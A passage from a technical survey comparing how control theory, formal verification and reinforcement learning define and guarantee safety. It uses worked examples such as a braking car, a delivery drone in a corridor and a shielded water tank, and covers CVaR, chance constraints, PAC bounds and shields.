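Entropic risk avoids this dilemma, at least when costs are not discounted, because calculating it step by step gives the same answer as calculating it all at once. This also means that optimising it takes little computation. In an earlier simulation of a stormwater system, Wang and Chapman used 30 processor cores and needed 10 minutes to optimise entropic risk and 136 hours to optimise CVaR, although they had not tuned the code for speed. This difference in speed probably helps explain why entropic risk was still the most common risk functional in research on autonomous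 systems when they published their survey, even though it fails two of the coherence axioms.

### Learning to avoid rare costs

A learning agent has to estimate risk from its own experience, which is difficult when the relevant outcomes are rare. If a batch contains 100 runs, an estimate of the 2% CVaR depends on just two of them. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using the mean and variance of all the runs. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which guarantees that the cost exceeds a limit with a probability of at most ε if

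mean + √(1/ε − 1) × standard deviation ≤ limit.

For ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. This condition is usually much stricter than necessary because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. For the flood example with ε = 0.05, the left-hand side is about 22, while the CVaR is 10 and the VaR is 0.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run as fast as possible while exceeding an energy limit in at most 2% of runs. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times and measured results over the second half of training. Canary exceeded the limit in 0.2% of runs, CPO in 3.0%, and a version of CPO that limits CVaR in 3.8%. A policy that satisfied the CVaR limit would also have met the 2% target, so the CVaR version must have failed to enforce its own constraint. Canary met the target all 30 times it was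 trained, but its average reward was only 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 123 for the CVaR version.

Canary was less impressive in a navigation task, where it met the target in 87% of training runs, as often as the CVaR version of CPO, but earned less reward (4.0 compared with 6.4). Tangri and Calliess also checked the common assumption that total cost follows a normal distribution. In the energy task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have understated the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million.

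*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits CVaR directly. Its agent learns the whole distribution of future costs, not only the average, and raises the penalty for cost when the CVaR of its recent runs is over the limit. Across ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, it had the lowest average cost in seven, including one tie. In the tasks that limit a robot's speed, its costs were 19% to 63% lower than those of leading alternatives.

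These scores are averages, so they do not show how much the method improved the worst outcomes, which it is designed to control. For a simulated hopping robot, Keswani and colleagues report an average cost of 12.5 with a spread of plus or minus 23.4. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means some results were above 25.

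## What does a guarantee of safety promise in each field?

Papers in all three fields offer "safety guarantees", and the phrase can mean anything from a theorem about every possible run to a limit on an average. Five questions bring out what a particular guarantee promises:

- What counts as a failure?
- Which disturbances and starting states does it cover?
- How long does it last?
- Does it hold while the system is learning, or only afterwards?
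- Is the evidence a proof, a statistical confidence bound or a set of test runs?

Tube-based model predictive control, which Brunke and colleagues describe, gives a typical guarantee from control theory. One controller plans a path using a simplified model without disturbances. A second, simpler controller keeps the real system close to that path, inside a region called the tube. The first controller plans the path so that the whole tube fits within every limit, which means the real system stays within them.

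For verification, *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.) At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses to accelerate at A or brake at B, and an unknown disturbance of at most d_max adds to the acceleration. The car never reaches the obstacle if it starts further away than its stopping distance at the weakest possible braking, B − d_max. With B at 5 m/s² and d_max at 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, as on the wet road considered earlier. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after doing so for T seconds. With A at 2 m/s² and T at 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s must be at least about 53.5 m from the obstacle to accelerate. Fulton and Platzer prove statements of this kind with the theorem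 prover KeYmaera X.

In reinforcement learning, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the agent's expected total cost stays within a budget in every training episode. This guarantee is stronger than most because it covers training.

| Question | Tube-based control | Braking car | Sampling-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
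| What is a failure? | The state or an action breaks a limit. | The car reaches the obstacle. | A policy's expected total cost exceeds the budget. |
| Which disturbances? | All within a known bound | All within a known bound | Normally distributed noise, averaged |
| Which starting states? | All from which the planner can find a valid plan | All that meet the distance condition | An average over a known distribution |
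| How long? | Indefinitely | Any number of control cycles | A fixed number of steps per episode |
| During learning? | The basic version does not learn. | The basic version does not learn. | In every episode, and for the final policy |
| What evidence? | Proof | Computer-checked proof | Proof, with a stated probability of being wrong |

The guarantees for tube-based control and the braking car are nearly the same, although they come from different fields. The learning guarantee differs from both in almost every row, starting with the definition of failure.

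Even a strict proof can use a lenient definition of failure. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations that others cause. A parked delivery robot is safe in this sense even if a cyclist rides into it.

### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees into three levels. At level III, the system never violates its hard constraints. At level II, it satisfies each constraint at each step with at least a stated probability. At level I, the lowest, the designer only encourages safety, either by penalising violations or by limiting the expected total cost, as in constrained MDPs.

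The levels cover only some of the five questions. They apply to a fixed number of steps and do not distinguish between safety during training and safety afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues use the same three categories but reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both phases. A method that only verifies a finished policy could therefore reach level III without being "provably safe" in their sense.

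A level I guarantee can also be much stronger than a level II guarantee, even though it ranks lower. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step spent in the failure set and 0 otherwise. A level I limit of 0.001 on the expected total cost means that at most 0.1% of runs include a failure. A level II limit of 0.1% on the probability of failure at each step allows an average of ten failed steps in a run of 10,000.

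### Chance in the run and chance in the data

When engineers learn from data, a guarantee can contain two probabilities. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, put both in one formula. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) In simplified notation, it is

P_data[ if the method certifies the system, then P_run[ the system stays safe ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

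The inner probability is over the disturbances in a run, and the outer one is over the data that the engineers happened to collect. Suppose a manufacturer certifies a design with ε = 1% and builds 1,000 robots. If the certificate is right, at most ten robots fail on average. But misleading data could make the 1% limit wrong for all 1,000 robots at once, and δ limits the chance of this.

A very small δ sounds impressive but is cheap to obtain. In the scenario approach, engineers draw N disturbances at random and look for a design that works for all of them. For a standard class of problems with n adjustable parameters, *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) gives a sufficient number of samples, which in the notation used here is

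N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/δ) + n − 1 ).

With ten parameters, ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, this is about 4,600 samples. Reducing δ to one in a billion takes only 30% more samples, while reducing ε to 0.1% takes ten times as many. A claim of "99.9999% confidence" therefore gives little information about how often the system fails.

The formula also limits only the chance that the method wrongly certifies a system, so a certified system is not necessarily safe with probability 1 − δ. If the method rejects nearly every system, most of the few it accepts could be unsafe. If an engineer keeps collecting new data until the method accepts a system, each attempt adds another chance of wrongly certifying it.

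Some guarantees contain further probabilities. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds a probability over starting states, so even a correct certificate can exclude a small share of them. In *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025), the inner probability is over possible versions of the machine rather than disturbances.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee for any one fixed starting state from a guarantee for all starting states together. If a guarantee holds with 99% confidence for each of 1,000 states separately, the same data could give wrong answers for ten of them on average.

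Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy's expected cost stays within budget. Their method draws many possible models of the system at random, adjusts them to fit the data, and accepts only policies whose expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every model. The guarantee requires that the true system lie within the range that the data suggest and that at least one sampled model be very close to it. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

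With δ = 0.005, the guarantee holds with 99% probability, but this does not mean that 99% of episodes are free of collisions. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, a policy that collides in 10% of episodes is within a budget of 0.1. Even when the guarantee holds, 1,000 training episodes could include about 100 collisions. Vignola and colleagues leave guarantees for individual states to future work.

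The proof also assumes that the engineers know a limit on how far the true system differs from their initial model, and that at least one policy is safe for every system within that limit. "Very close" is also a strict requirement. For episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a safety margin of 0.1 in the budget, one sampled model must predict every variable to within 0.0000005. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this can require many samples and report that far fewer work in practice. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car, which stayed safe throughout three training runs. The proof doesn't cover those tests, because they used neural networks instead of the models in the theorem.

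### How long does the guarantee last?

Suppose a system fails with probability 0.0001 at each step, whatever has happened so far. The probability of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N,

which is about 1% for 100 steps, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A car whose computer acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. For any constant rate above zero, however small, the probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

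A limit on the probability of failure at each step is even less informative about the whole run if failures at different steps are related. Over 10,000 steps, a limit of 0.0001 per step is consistent with 0.01% of runs failing, if one run in 10,000 fails at every step, or with every run failing once, if the failures are spread evenly across the steps. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) argues that limits per step misrepresent the risk of a mission for this reason. Engineers can enforce a limit for the whole run by dividing it among the steps, so that 1% over 10,000 steps becomes one in a million per step, but this is often far too cautious.

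Some of the terminology is ambiguous. Brunke and colleagues use "chance constraint" for a limit at each step, but elsewhere the term can apply to a whole run. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out that "joint chance constraint" has a similar ambiguity, since it can cover all the steps of a mission or only several constraints at one step.

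A limit on the probability of failure over a whole run gives no protection against a second failure, such as another collision. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) derives policies that optimise a control objective while keeping a run safe with a given probability. These policies must keep a record of whether a failure has occurred. Once it has, the run counts as unsafe whatever happens next, so the policy optimises only the control objective.

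Schmid and colleagues also note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. It can be above zero if the danger fades over time. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds up the probabilities that the first failure happens at each step. If this probability starts at 0.0001 and falls by 1% per step, the total over an endless run is 1%. The danger can fade even when there is no limit on the size of disturbances, for example if they tend to shrink as the system settles down.

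Wu and colleagues prove a stricter result for systems with bounded, independent disturbances, where any disturbance within the bounds can occur. Such a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set, which no allowed disturbance can push it out of. Otherwise, from every state, some sequence of disturbances leads to failure, and in an endless run such a sequence eventually occurs. Even a guarantee that allows some failures therefore requires the invariant set that control theorists use to define safety. Wu and colleagues compute such a set first, then use data to certify that the system probably reaches it without failing on the way.

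### Four meanings of "robust"

In control theory, a robust controller's guarantee holds for every disturbance or modelling error within stated bounds, but what it guarantees depends on the method. According to Brunke and colleagues, classical robust control guarantees stability, and robust model predictive control also guarantees that states and actions stay within set limits. As with the parking system, stability alone does not prevent a collision.

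A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best average result under the worst of them. That policy is not necessarily safer. In the toy reservoir, suppose holding water back has a 1% to 3% chance of causing an overflow the next day. At 3%, always holding is worth about 97 and always releasing 60, so the robust policy holds. It would still hold if the range went up to 70%, because the reward includes no separate penalty for floods.

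In signal temporal logic, robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. Tumova and colleagues use an underwater vehicle to show that the path with the largest margin can differ from the path on which the vehicle can withstand the strongest currents. For example, a path 3 m from some rocks has a larger margin than one 2 m away. But if the current could push the vehicle 5 m on the first path and only 1 m on the second, the second is safer. They instead compute the largest disturbances under which the vehicle can still complete its task, so that an operator can compare them with the conditions at sea.

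For neural networks, robustness usually means that small changes to an input do not change the output. A verifier might prove that a network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. If the photograph shows a stop sign and the network labels it a speed limit sign, the proof can still hold, and the network then mislabels every image within that distance.

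### The model and the world

Fulton and Platzer argue that an engineer cannot safely ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it might still happen during a long drive. If the probability is 5% per hour, the disturbance has a 99.4% chance of happening at least once in 100 hours. But the same argument applies to disturbances larger than d_max, which their proof leaves out. A proof shows that a model is safe only against the dangers within the bounds that people chose for it.

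According to Krasowski and colleagues, the model can be much simpler than the real system as long as it allows for everything relevant the system could do. Without such a model, engineers cannot give hard guarantees. Methods that work directly from recorded data still need assumptions. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) group the guarantees from these methods into three types. The first is statistical and relies on how the engineers sampled the data. The second relies on a limit to how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. The third relies on a known structure, such as one quantity always rising with another.

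The usual response to this problem is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer describe ModelPlex, a tool that turns a proved specification into a test that a computer can run at every control cycle. The test checks whether the model allows the change in state over that cycle. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s and the disturbance is at most 1 m/s² either way, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be between 19.4 and 19.6 m/s. A reading of 19.8 means the model is wrong, perhaps because of ice.

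The warning may come too late, because at that rate of braking the car needs 100 m to stop, and the proof allowed it to come within about 50 m of the obstacle. The test also depends on the sensors, so it cannot detect a second obstacle that is missing from both the model and the measurements.

Fulton and Platzer also use the test to supervise a learning agent. While the model matches what happens, the agent may choose only actions the proof shows to be safe. After a mismatch it may choose any action, because the proof no longer identifies the safe ones. A refined version rewards the agent for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings, and in experiments this quickly brought the agent back to states that the model described well. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost unless engineers can bound how far reality departs from the model.

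## When do the definitions disagree about the same system?

Suppose a delivery drone makes flights of 100 steps and must stay inside a corridor between buildings. Every step outside the corridor is unsafe. The engineers designed the drone for gusts up to a certain strength, and they have three policies to choose from:

- Policy A spends 50 steps outside the corridor on 1% of flights.
- Policy B spends one step outside on 40% of flights.
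- Policy C spends all 100 steps outside on 0.2% of flights, but only when a gust exceeds the design limit.

On all other flights the drone stays inside. A and B can leave the corridor even in gusts within the limit.

| Test | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps at most 0.45 | 0.5, fails | 0.4, passes | 0.2, passes |
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 5% | 1%, passes | 40%, fails | 0.2%, passes |
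| 5% CVaR of unsafe steps at most 2 | 10, fails | 1, passes | 4, fails |
| No unsafe steps in any gust within the design limit | fails | fails | passes |
| Most unsafe steps on any flight, however strong the gust | 50 | 1 | 100 |

A different set of policies passes each of the four tests that have a pass mark. Policy C passes three, more than A or B, but it ranks last in a worst-case comparison with no limit on the gusts.

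Which of the three is safest depends on what lies outside the corridor. Over 1,000 flights, A spends a total of about 500 steps outside, spread over 10 flights. B spends 400 steps outside, one on each of 400 flights, and C spends 200 steps outside, spread over two flights. If the corridor has brick walls, one step outside destroys the drone, so B loses 400 drones, A loses 10 and C loses two. If the harm is noise over people's gardens, the total time outside matters and A is the worst. If a drone can stray safely for a moment but soon meets other aircraft, B could easily be the safest, because it never stays outside for more than one step.

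Which policies count as safe also depends on the thresholds. Raising the expected budget from 0.45 to 0.5 makes all three policies acceptable. B has the lowest CVaR at the 5% level, but C has the lowest at the 25% level, at 0.8, and the highest at the 0.2% level, at 100. At the 25% level, a CVaR limit of 2 accepts every policy. Two engineers who both use CVaR can therefore rank the policies differently if they choose different levels.

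Whether a system counts as safe can also change during a flight. Constrained MDPs normally apply their budget only from the start of a run, but *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that the budget should hold after every history the system could reach. After the first unsafe step, A has 49 more to come, C has 99 and B has none. If the expected number of unsafe steps still to come may never exceed 2, only B passes.

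*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a disagreement of this kind in trained policies. The study tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with 1,000-step episodes and an expected-cost budget of 25. On one task, policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but their 10% CVaR, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, was 139. Those episodes therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost, and the rest averaged below 6.

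Of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, this was the only one in which the two criteria disagreed. In the other eight, the mean cost was already over budget. The CPO policies were also poor at the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best policies. So the criteria can disagree, but these results do not show that they often do.

### Which definitions imply which

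Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of H steps, and p the probability that N is at least 1. Then

p ≤ E[N] ≤ H p.

The left-hand inequality holds because every episode that counts towards p contains at least one unsafe step, and the right-hand one because no episode contains more than H. E[N] equals p multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. That average is 1 for B, so its expected cost and violation probability are both 0.4. The average is 100 for C, so its expected cost is 100 times its violation probability.

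If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the violation probability is therefore also at most δ. But when the violation probability is at most δ, the expected number of unsafe steps can be as high as δ times the episode length. A 5% chance constraint on a 100-step flight, for example, guarantees only that the expected number is at most 5. An engineer who wants to enforce that chance constraint by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps has to set the limit at 0.05. All three drone policies exceed this limit, although A and C meet the chance constraint comfortably.

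Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much reward the stricter budget gives up. In the notation used here, the best policy under the chance constraint earns at most

μ δ (H − 1)

more than the best policy with an expected budget of δ. Here μ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unsafe step at that budget. If an unsafe step is worth 10 in reward, a 5% constraint on a 100-step flight gives a bound of 49.5. The bound assumes that the learning system can represent any policy, and it is tighter when the constraint is easy to satisfy. Chen and colleagues also describe the expected-cost constraint as the more lenient of the two, but that depends on the numbers. With a budget of δ it is the stricter one, and with a budget of Hδ it is the more lenient.

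For costs that are never negative, CVaR has a similar relationship to the mean:

E[N] ≤ CVaR at level α ≤ E[N] / α.

A 5% CVaR of at most 2 guarantees an expected cost of at most 2. It also guarantees that at most 5% of flights have more than two unsafe steps, because CVaR is never lower than value-at-risk. But it doesn't limit the probability that a flight includes an unsafe step. A drone that strayed for one step on every flight would have a CVaR of 1, which meets the limit. A CVaR limit b below 1 does restrict that probability to at most αb. For example, a 5% CVaR of at most 0.5 means that at most 2.5% of flights include an unsafe step.

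A limit on the cost of each step keeps the total cost within budget only if the limit is low enough. *MDPO* (2026), which presents a learning method for dexterous robots, states that when costs are discounted, the step limit must be at most (1 − γ) times the total budget. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, the step limit can be at most 0.1. If it is 0.5, neither constraint implies the other. A policy that costs 0.4 at every step stays within the step limit, but its discounted total approaches 40 as the run gets longer. A policy that has a cost of 5 at one step and no other costs stays within the budget but breaks the step limit.

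The control theorist's guarantee implies a chance constraint if we can estimate how often disturbances exceed their bound. If a drone never leaves the corridor in gusts within the limit, and stronger gusts occur on at most 0.2% of flights, then p is at most 0.2% and the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.2. Without that estimate, the proof does not bound p. A chance constraint does not imply the control theorist's guarantee, since A satisfies a 1% chance constraint even though ordinary gusts can push it out of the corridor.

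Most of these differences disappear when the permitted cost is zero, because a budget of zero for expected cost rules out any cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO* to turn the requirement that unsafe states never occur into an ordinary constrained MDP with a budget of zero. The definitions therefore conflict mainly over how to count permitted failures.

### How discounting weakens the bound

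Most learning algorithms discount the cost, which weakens the link between expected cost and the probability of failure. The probability of an unsafe step at any time up to step T satisfies

p ≤ γ^(−T) × E[ Σ γ^t U(t) ],

where U(t) is 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The factor γ^(−T) is needed because discounting multiplies a failure at step T by γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, it is about 152. A drone that was certain to crash at step 500, and was safe until then, would have an expected discounted cost of only 0.0066. A budget of 0.01 would accept it.

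*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by shrinking the budget for expected discounted cost. If that cost is at most γ^T δ, the system stays safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99, keeping the probability of becoming unsafe within 5% over 500 steps requires a budget of about 0.00033. The guarantee ends at step T, so the designer must choose a horizon even if the system will keep running.

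Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for episodes with steps numbered from 0 to T. They give each step a small allowance, so that an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. They show that the violation probability is then at most κδ, where

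κ = ( 1 + γ^(−1) + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−T) ) / (T + 1).

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the policy meets the chance constraint as written. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, κ is about 30, so a designer who asks for a violation probability of at most 1% is guaranteed only that it is at most about 30%. A designer who asks for 5% gets no guarantee, because the bound is above 100%. The factor is 30 instead of 152 because the allowance is discounted too, which cuts the total allowance to about a fifth of δ. With γ = 0.999, κ falls to about 1.3.

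Designers who need the exact chance constraint can divide the allowance by κ, but Mestres and colleagues note that this makes the constraint more conservative. Either way, the result does not hold in reverse, because many policies that satisfy the chance constraint fail the expected-cost version, for the same reason that A and C fail a budget of 0.05.

Despite these problems, people who want to limit a probability sometimes train on expected cost, mostly for a practical reason. Ordinary learning algorithms can treat an expected cost like a reward, but Chen and colleagues had to derive a new formula before such algorithms could work directly on the probability that a whole run is safe. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adds that chance constraints are harder to learn because they depend on the probability of an event in the tail of the cost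 distribution.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, on one definition of safety and tested it on another. Their theory covers chance constraints directly, but they found that a signal recording only whether the whole run was safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives so little information. They therefore trained the robot on a smoothed version of the discounted cost, in simulated 10-second episodes with 50 decisions a second, and then measured the share of episodes with at least one violation.

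In a walking task, the method of Mestres and colleagues had far fewer violations than an ordinary learning algorithm with no safety constraint, and eventually earned a comparable reward. In a squatting task, the ordinary algorithm did about as well as theirs when it had a well-chosen penalty for unsafe states, although finding that penalty took trial and error. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The low violation rates are therefore evidence that the training method works, but they don't confirm the theoretical guarantees.

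### Should a safety limit be an average?

A budget of 0.45 unsafe steps per flight allows 0.45% of flights to be unsafe from start to finish, or 45% of flights to include one unsafe step. Critics object to both. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that constrained MDPs "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures", as happens with C. Tomashevskiy is more concerned about isolated unsafe actions, as with B. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy may even violate safety in every run if the total stays within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's budget of 25, for example, would allow 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

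Oh and colleagues want the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They assume that engineers know only bounds on the disturbances, and they argue that an average conflicts with the idea of an operational design domain, within which a system should never fail in a certain way. Wagner and colleagues take a similar view of collisions. They think it makes no sense to speak of an acceptable amount of catastrophic failure, and that a positive budget in such cases is an algorithm setting that doesn't belong in the problem statement.

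This standard is stricter than the one safety engineers use, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. Someone can prefer the engineers' standard and still agree with Oh and colleagues that an average is the wrong way to express it, because an average combines how often a system fails with how badly it fails.

Policy C is an awkward case for the critics. Of the three policies, it is the best example of a rare catastrophe that fits within an expected budget, but it is also the only one that meets their own criterion, if the bound on gusts is the design limit. C fails on exactly the flights where gusts exceed that bound, so a requirement of zero failures within the bound excludes all of its failures. Assessing those flights requires estimating how often they occur, which means using a probability above zero again.

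Defenders of probabilistic limits also argue that disturbances may have no bound. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes known bounds as uncommon in practice, and notes that standard methods for estimating a robot's position, such as Kalman filtering, naturally give rise to potentially unbounded errors. If gusts are normally distributed and independent at each step, a long enough run will probably include one above any given design limit. If a strong enough gust can push the drone out of the corridor from anywhere, no policy has a failure probability of zero, so the strict criterion rejects every policy, however good. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore limits the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time.

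Perfect safety is sometimes possible even with unbounded noise. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved a 2021 paper's theorem that a common type of barrier function keeps systems with random noise safe with probability one. It proved that another type does give this guarantee, and used that type to repair the condition for the common one. Whether a system can be kept safe with probability one depends on how quickly the controller's push back towards safety grows, relative to the noise, near the boundary. The paper also discusses the role of unlimited control force in these guarantees, which matters in practice because real motors have a maximum force.

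The other main defence of expected budgets is that some costs add up. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained learning as the standard approach to safe exploration. They argued that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that equal sums of costs typically mean equal amounts of risk. This is reasonable for noise or wear, but much less plausible for the drone in a corridor with brick walls, where A and B have similar totals (500 and 400 unsafe steps per 1,000 flights) but B crashes 40 times as often. Ray and colleagues also point out that constrained MDPs can use chance constraints or CVaR instead, so they are defending constraints in general more than averages, although their own benchmark evaluates policies by expected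 total cost.

Wagner and colleagues accept that positive budgets suit resource use and wear, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. This example supports adding up energy use within a run, as with the electric car, but not averaging it across runs as expected cost does, because charge left over from one mission cannot cover a shortfall in another. A robot that needs 50% of its battery on half of its missions and 140% on the other half needs 95% on average, but it is stranded half the time. The battery needs a limit on the total in every run, one of the seven formulations described earlier. An average across runs is appropriate when somebody pays the combined bill, such as a company that replaces worn brake pads across a fleet.

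Strict limits can also reduce performance, which is the usual complaint about worst-case methods. Wachi, Shen and Sui expect constraints that must hold with probability one to give more safety but usually less reward. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy within an expected budget of 0.5 chooses between two actions with equal probability. A strict filter would block one of the actions, which rules out this policy. The example is correct, but whether the lost reward matters again depends on what the cost represents. Choosing at random is reasonable if the cost is a higher electricity bill, but few people would accept it if the cost is hitting a pedestrian.

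Oh and colleagues reply that a good enough safety filter does not reduce performance in the long run, but they compare against the best policy that never fails, not the best policy within a positive budget. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that a stricter limit reduces return much more on some tasks than on others. On a navigation task with many hazards, they tried four ways of tightening the constraint. Return fell towards zero, yet the 10% CVaR stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the CVaR within the budget without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, but in the navigation tasks the safe episodes either achieved little or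 were too rare.

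## What happens when methods from different fields are combined?

Most methods that combine these fields train an agent with reinforcement learning and add a component from verification or control theory that can overrule it. The agent learns to maximise its average reward, while the component enforces a rule on every run, so the designer has to decide which definition of safety the whole system must meet. Enforcing the rule on every run means treating a one-in-a-million accident like a likely one. Taking probabilities into account lets the agent accept small risks, but then it may sometimes break the rule.

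### Shields

A shield checks a learning agent's actions against a temporal-logic specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in when a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule for closing the valve is

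G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ),

where ∧ means "and" and X means "one second later". The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the agent has to learn which levels are cheapest.

To compute the shield, the designers translate the specification into an automaton, which tracks how long the valve has kept its setting and moves to an error state if anything breaks a rule. They also write an abstraction, a finite model of every way the water level could change. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states, in which an opponent picks the next observation and the shield picks the valve setting. An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of all states from which the shield can avoid the error state forever. The winning region is the finite counterpart of the largest invariant safe set in control theory.

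The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the opponent does. At 94 litres it forbids opening the valve, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and the level could rise by 6 litres to 100. At 93 litres it allows opening the valve, because the level could reach only 99. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it could open again.

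A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces unsafe ones, so it also works with a policy that has finished learning. The agent can also submit a ranked list, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action.

A post-posed shield replaces unsafe actions after the agent proposes them, so designers must decide what the agent should learn from a replaced proposal. If they give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalizing the proposal discourages such actions but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

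Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield interferes as little as its abstraction permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would have a nonzero probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent did next. In the real tank this probability might be tiny. The shield would block opening the valve at 94 litres even if the inflow reached 2 litres per second only once a year.

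The safety proof also depends on the abstraction, because the shield only has to work in environments that match it. If a leak makes the level fall faster than the abstraction allows, the game counts as won once the shield observes this, and the shield allows every action from then on.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Every shield with a reported computation time took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing performance. One of its rules stopped the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. This rule is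 a safety property in the verification sense, even though surfacing harms nobody.

The absence of violations is expected given the proof, especially in the grid worlds, where the abstraction matched the environment exactly. The faster learning is more informative, but part of it probably came from extra updates, since a shielded agent in the grid worlds could update its estimates for two to four actions at once after proposing an unsafe one.

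*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes probabilistic shields, which calculate how likely the system is to stay safe after each action and block actions for which that probability is below a threshold. Designers can trade safety against performance by adjusting the threshold, but as with any per-step limit, the small risks that the shield allows can add up over a run.

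Other shields check only a limited number of steps ahead, which saves computation but gives up the guarantee for all future time. Suppose a car is 39 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. A crash is already unavoidable, but with braking it is more than three seconds away, so a shield that checks one second ahead would not detect it. Könighofer and colleagues report that one team wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and used shields with limited look-ahead to produce the safest Atari agents then available.

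### Safety filters on continuous systems

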